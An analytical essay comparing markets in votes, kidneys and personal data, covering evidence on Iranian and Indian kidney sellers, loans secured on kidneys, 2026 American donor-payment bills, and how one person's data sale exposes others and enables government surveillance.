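Evidence about how Iranian kidney sellers fare afterwards is mixed. *A fair exchange*, an article in favour of paying donors in England, cites a study of 60 Iranian donors in which 78% were satisfied and 22% regretted donating. It adds that poor medical care before and after the operation may explain some of the regret. *Iranian kidney donors* reports a survey with much worse results. Three-quarters of the sellers had not achieved their goals at all, and 76% thought kidney sales should be banned. Given another chance, 39% would rather beg and 60% would rather borrow from a loan shark. *Challenges and Opportunities in the Supply of Living Kidney Donation* mentions reports that 60% of paid donors in Iran had bad health afterwards.

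These figures don't compare sellers with similar people who kept both kidneys. Poor labourers often have debts and bad health anyway, so nobody can tell from the figures how much of the harm came from the sale. But most sellers sold to solve a money problem, and the survey with the worse results suggests that the sale often didn't solve it.

In *Brother, Can You Spare a Kidney?* (Stanford Magazine, 2011), Debra Satz describes a study of people in India who had sold a kidney, mostly to pay off debts. Five years later, many were still in debt, and most would not advise anyone else to sell. Satz concludes that we can't treat these sellers as the well-informed traders of economics textbooks. A seller learns how the operation will affect her only years later, and the risks are greater where people lack clean water and good food.

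Desperation also affects how many people offer to sell. In November 2026, International Business Times' *Some Iranians Are Reportedly Offering Their Organs to Repay Debts* described workers offering kidneys, liver tissue and bone marrow to keep their homes. A fall in incomes can therefore increase the supply of organs just as a rise in price can, so a large number of willing sellers might be a sign of recession rather than of a successful market.

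Moeindarbari and Feizi reply that the market did not make these people poor. They add that an offer to sell a kidney is reliable evidence of desperation, which the state could use to find people who need help. This would be cruel if the state helped only after the operation, but in Mashhad the foundation steps in before it. Staff explain the risks, try to solve the person's money problems and put legal obstacles in the way, and most would-be sellers never sell. That resembles Okun's view that a society that closes off a desperate way out has a duty to provide a better one.

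Poverty distorts consent much less in vote sales than in kidney sales. An offer of two years' wages for a kidney is far harder to refuse than the $5 that Nora got for her vote, which is too little to save anyone's house. So people who want to ban vote sales mainly to protect poor sellers have a stronger reason to ban kidney sales.

### When a kidney becomes security for a loan

Satz's most original argument is that a kidney market can limit the options of people who never sell a kidney. In parts of rural Tamil Nadu, in southern India, where many people have sold kidneys, lenders treat a kidney as security for a loan. A woman who doesn't want to sell hers may therefore find it harder to borrow. In her own 2008 paper, also called *The moral limits of markets*, Satz calls this the strongest argument against kidney markets.

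Suppose a moneylender lends $1,000 each to many villagers. Half are reliable borrowers, 10% of whom fail to repay, and the rest are less reliable, with 30% failing to repay. He can't tell the two groups apart, so he expects to lose 20% of his loans. To break even, he must collect $1,250 from everyone who repays, since 80% of $1,250 is $1,000.

Then the lender begins to accept kidneys as security. Reliable borrowers have less to fear from pledging a kidney, so most of them agree, and he starts to treat a refusal as a sign that the borrower is risky. If he assumes that everyone who refuses is in the 30% group, he will demand $1,429 from them, since 70% of $1,429 is about $1,000. A reliable borrower who would never pledge her kidney then pays $179 more for the same loan.

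The factory owner in the discussion of the secret ballot used the same reasoning when he guessed the politics of the workers who kept their votes private. In both cases, people who don't want to trade lose something because others trade.

Every market changes the options of people outside it to some extent. If half a town's residents take second jobs and bid up rents, the other half pay more for their flats, yet hardly anyone would ban second jobs. Satz accepts that price effects are common. But according to a summary of her argument in Pomona College's *Kidney Markets* (2023), she thinks people "should not have to pay a cost for refusing to sell" parts of their bodies, because their relationship to their bodies deserves special protection from the market.

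Readers who share that conviction will find the argument powerful, but it supports a narrower remedy than a ban. A state could allow kidney sales and refuse to enforce loans secured on kidneys. This might not be enough, because the Tamil lenders didn't rely on legal enforcement. But India already bans kidney sales, and the practice developed anyway. So Satz's example shows that a kidney trade can harm people who don't sell, but it doesn't show that a legal trade would harm them more than an illegal one does.

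A market can also give better options to people who don't buy or sell in it. Women make up most living donors in many countries, and Moeindarbari and Feizi suggest that some of them give in to pressure from their families. In Mashhad about 85% of the sellers were men. A wife can more easily refuse to give her husband a kidney if he can buy one. *Challenges and Opportunities* reports that only 12% of living donors' kidneys in Iran go to someone the donor knows, compared with over 90% in Britain. Opponents can fairly read the gap as a sign that payment discourages generosity, and very few people in Mashhad donated a kidney without being paid. But some of the people who would have donated without a market may not have wanted to.

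### The buyer gets health

Someone who buys a kidney may gain many years of life, but he gains no authority over the seller or her neighbours. He can't tax them, arrest them or choose their schools.

A kidney seller also bears most of the harm from the sale herself, including the pain, lost wages and medical risk. She may underestimate these, as many Indian sellers did, but she has good reason to consider them when she sets her price. Nora, by contrast, could sell her vote cheaply because her neighbours bore nearly all of the expected loss.

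This explains how Epstein can oppose vote sales and still see little reason to regulate organ transplants. He objected to vote sales because buyers would use the votes to raid a common pool. A kidney isn't part of any pool, and a transplant spares the public treasury the cost of dialysis. His objection is about harm to outsiders rather than exploitation or degradation of the seller, so the two views are consistent, although critics sometimes accuse people who hold both of inconsistency.

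Someone can also consistently accept vote sales but oppose kidney sales. They may think that vote sales do little harm when only a few people sell, and that no decent society lets people sell a kidney to pay their rent. Brennan and Jaworski's rule treats both sales alike, so it does little to explain why people disagree about them.

### American proposals in 2026

The National Organ Transplant Act forbids Americans to buy or sell organs for "valuable consideration". Congress has been considering two ways to increase donation without repealing the ban.

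The less controversial bill, the Living Donor Protection Act, would remove insurance and medical leave obstacles to donation. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in early December 2026 (PKD Foundation, 2026; National Kidney Foundation, 2026). It would not pay donors, so it raises none of the difficulties of a market. People who think donors should not lose money can support it whether or not they think donors should be allowed to make money.

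The other bill comes much closer to payment. The *End Kidney Deaths Act* (2025) would give anyone who donates a kidney to a stranger a tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years. The credit is refundable, so a donor who owes no tax would still get the full amount. If the donor died early, the rest of the $50,000 would become due at once. The credit would cover kidneys removed from 2027 to 2036. The bill would not treat the credit as valuable consideration under the transplant law.

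That last provision changes the law's definition of a sale, but economically the credit is still a payment for a kidney. Other parts of the bill protect sellers and patients. Donors are not allowed to know who will receive the kidney, so patients cannot outbid one another. The money is paid over five years, so it is of little use to someone who urgently needs rent, and a moneylender would find it awkward as security. However the payments are scheduled, a poor person still has more reason than a rich one to want $50,000.

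The bill's supporters estimate that each transplant saves taxpayers about $500,000. At the 2023 rate, the state would pay roughly $22 million for each year's donors to about 447 people who would have donated anyway. Each additional donor would save $450,000 after the $50,000 credit, so about 50 more donors a year would cover that cost. The scheme would lose money only if payment drove away a large share of today's donors or attracted almost no new ones, and neither seems likely with an offer that large.

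The bill had 30 Democratic and 18 Republican sponsors, but it was still in committee in July 2026, according to LegiScan's page on the *End Kidney Deaths Act* (2025). Unless both houses pass it before the present Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### How one person's data exposes another

Companies often buy personal data, though they seldom pay in cash. The research firm Nielsen gives people rewards for access to their browsing and purchases, while Facebook and Google provide free services. Most people give up their data for very little, and economists used to take this as evidence that they don't much care about privacy.

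Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) offer another explanation in *Too Much Data*. Data about one person reveals things about others who resemble her, so a person whose friends and relatives have already sold their data has little left to protect. Their example involves two people and is easier to follow in dollars.

Nora and her sister Ruth have such similar genes, habits and health that complete data about one reveals 90% of what there is to know about the other. A platform would gain $100 from knowing everything about either sister. Nora would give up her privacy for $50. Ruth, who hides an illness from her employer, would want $300.

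If the sisters' data were unrelated, the market would work well. The platform would buy Nora's data for between $50 and $100. It would not buy Ruth's, because she wants more for it than it is worth to the platform.

But their data is related. Once Nora sells, the platform knows 90% of Ruth's secrets, and Ruth has lost $270 worth of privacy without selling anything. Her own data would reveal only the remaining 10%, so she would now accept $30 for it. The same is true of Nora. If she expects Ruth to sell, her own sale gives away only the last 10% of her privacy, and she will accept $5. The general rule is

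price = value of privacy × (1 − share that other people's data already reveals).

The platform can therefore buy both sisters' data for $35 in total, less than the $50 it would have to pay for Nora's alone.

| | Unrelated data: Nora sells for $50 | Related data: both sisters sell | No sales allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | $0 | −$45 | $0 |
| Ruth | $0 | −$270 | $0 |
| Platform | +$50 | +$165 | $0 |
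| Total | +$50 | −$150 | $0 |

When people's data is related, a law closing the market makes them better off overall. Ruth loses the most when the market is open, and an economist who saw her sell for $30 would conclude that she valued her privacy at a tenth of what she does.

The low prices depend on what each sister expects the other to do. If each were sure that the other would refuse, Nora would hold out for $50 and Ruth for $300. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform can choose the result it likes best. Without that assumption, the platform could still pay Nora her full $50, and Ruth would still lose $270.

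In their full model, a person's data is an imperfect record of her, so the price falls less. The platform still pays less for two people's data than for one person's when the correlation between the two people is above about 0.85. They also found that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse.

The harm occurs only if someone, like Ruth, values her privacy more than the platform values the data. If Ruth valued her privacy at only $80, the platform's knowledge would be worth more than the sisters' privacy and the sales would be efficient, though the platform would still take nearly all the benefit.

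Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could handle the data and remove the part that reveals information about other people. Ordinary anonymisation instead hides the person who shared the data. In the example, the platform would learn only the 10% about Nora that has nothing to do with Ruth. Nora's loss and the platform's gain would both be small, and Ruth would lose nothing. It would be hard to work out which facts about Nora reveal something about Ruth, because the platform's business is to find connections that nobody else has noticed.

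### What happens with thousands of people

*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) studies a larger market, in which a data company buys information from many consumers and sells it to a manufacturer, who uses it to set prices. The data company has to pay each consumer only for the harm that her own disclosure does to her, not for the harm that her data does to others or that their data does to her.

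Suppose a shop would pay $10,000 to know what a town of 100,000 people will spend on coffee. The estimate would be almost the same without any one resident's data, so a resident who sells hers can expect it to have almost no effect on the prices she pays, and she might accept a cent. If everyone reasons like this, the data costs $1,000 in total, and the shop can then raise its prices for the whole town. Bergemann and colleagues found that the gap between the data's value and its price widens as the number of consumers grows. In a very large market, the data company captures the entire value of the information.

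Anonymous data doesn't prevent this, and the price of Nora's coffee still goes up even though her identity stays private. Bergemann and colleagues show that when consumers are similar, the data company prefers to collect data without names because that data costs less to buy.

Sharing personal data doesn't always harm other people. A driver who shares her location helps other drivers avoid a traffic jam, and a reader's purchases can lead a stranger to a good book. Data sharing does the most harm when consumers already know what they want, because they learn little from each other while the manufacturer learns a lot about them. A law against selling data would lose the benefits of sharing it. Casella and Macé found that a vote market beats ordinary majority voting only under restrictive assumptions, so a law against selling votes loses benefits less often.

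Most privacy laws rely on consent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains why consent doesn't solve the problem. The platform learns about Ruth from data that Nora validly agreed to share, and nobody asks Ruth. *Data Governance* also claims that this makes data different from every other resource people allocate. That goes too far, because Carl never agreed to sell anything either.

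### Cheap data and cheap votes

Data is cheap for much the same reason that votes are cheap in Cowen's and Neeman's arguments. Each seller considers only her own small loss. In both markets, people who expect others to sell have less reason to refuse, and the sellers can all end up worse off than if nobody had sold.

A town where most people refuse to sell their votes would be fairly safe from a buyer, who achieves nothing until he has enough votes to change the result and then gets everything at once. If 40% of the voters sell and the measure fails, third parties have lost nothing. Data has no such threshold. The first few sales usually reveal the most, and later ones mostly confirm what the buyer already knows, so a minority of sellers can expose a majority who refuse.

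Poverty also plays a different role with data. People rarely give up their data to cover the rent, because the price is too low to help. More often, they give it up because they don't know what it will reveal. But if platforms paid cash, the poor would probably sell first, as they would with votes. Apart from the seller, data reveals most about people who resemble the seller, so poor sellers would mostly expose other poor people.

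The main difference is that buying a majority of votes gives the buyer legal power over people, while buying personal data gives the buyer knowledge and influence. A platform that knows about Ruth's illness can show her advertisements, charge her more or sell the information to an insurer. These things may hurt her badly, but in most cases she can refuse to buy, or look for another insurer or job. Somebody who buys a majority of the town's votes can raise her taxes and send the police if she doesn't pay.

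Selling personal data can still affect how people vote. A campaign could buy data to find the voters whom a particular message would frighten. Umbers's distinction between persuading voters and filling in their ballots applies here too, since a voter who sees a targeted advertisement can still listen to the other side and change her mind. But the secret ballot protects her much less if anyone, including her employer or landlord, can buy data that reveals how she is likely to vote.

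### When the government buys the data

Personal data gives its buyer knowledge, while a vote gives its buyer a share of the power to command. That difference shrinks when the buyer is a government, which already has the power to command. Suppose Nora sells her phone's location history, which shows that she spends every Thursday evening at Ruth's house, near a dozen other phones whose owners are planning a protest. A government agency that buys the data now knows about the group. The police could then visit Ruth, who sold nothing and can't opt out of the visit.

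American law treats government demands for data differently from government purchases. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain records of a person's past movements from a phone company. The police in that case had demanded the records rather than bought them from a broker. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it did not read the ruling as requiring a warrant for data it had bought.

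In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying information that they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended. Montana restricted such purchases by its own agencies in 2025. Congress moved faster against foreign governments, with a 2024 law that bars data brokers from supplying Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. That order of priorities is hard to defend on the ground of power alone, since only Ruth's own government can arrest her in her own town.

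A warrant rule would deal with much of the problem. A judge could ask whether the police have a good reason to look at Ruth, which neither Nora nor the broker has any incentive to do. But a judge could not review a vote sale in this way without deciding which candidates deserve to win.

Data and votes differ even when the buyer is a government. Data makes a government better at using the powers it already has, and voters can remove a government that abuses those powers. But someone who buys a majority of the votes decides who holds those powers, and can keep voters from taking them back.

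### Four goods and four questions

In this table, "company shares" means shareholders' votes sold without the shares. It excludes ordinary share sales because they pass on the risk of loss along with the vote.

| | Who bears the cost? | Can they refuse? | What power does the buyer gain? | Does poverty distort consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Everyone whom the elected government rules, mostly people outside the deal | No, unless they move away | With a majority, legal command over everyone, backed by force | Somewhat: the poor would do most of the selling, but at prices low enough to turn down |
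| Company shares | The other shareholders | Partly: they can sell their shares, but often only after the price has fallen | Control of the company's property, within its charter and under the eye of the courts | Seldom |
| Kidneys | Mainly the seller, and sometimes people who won't pledge a kidney for a loan | The seller can, though debt makes it hard; other borrowers can't escape the lender's new terms | Better health, and no authority over anyone | Severely |
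| Personal data | The seller and people who resemble her | No, because other people's data exposes them | Knowledge and influence; for a government, more effective use of powers it already has | Somewhat: ignorance and low prices matter more than need |
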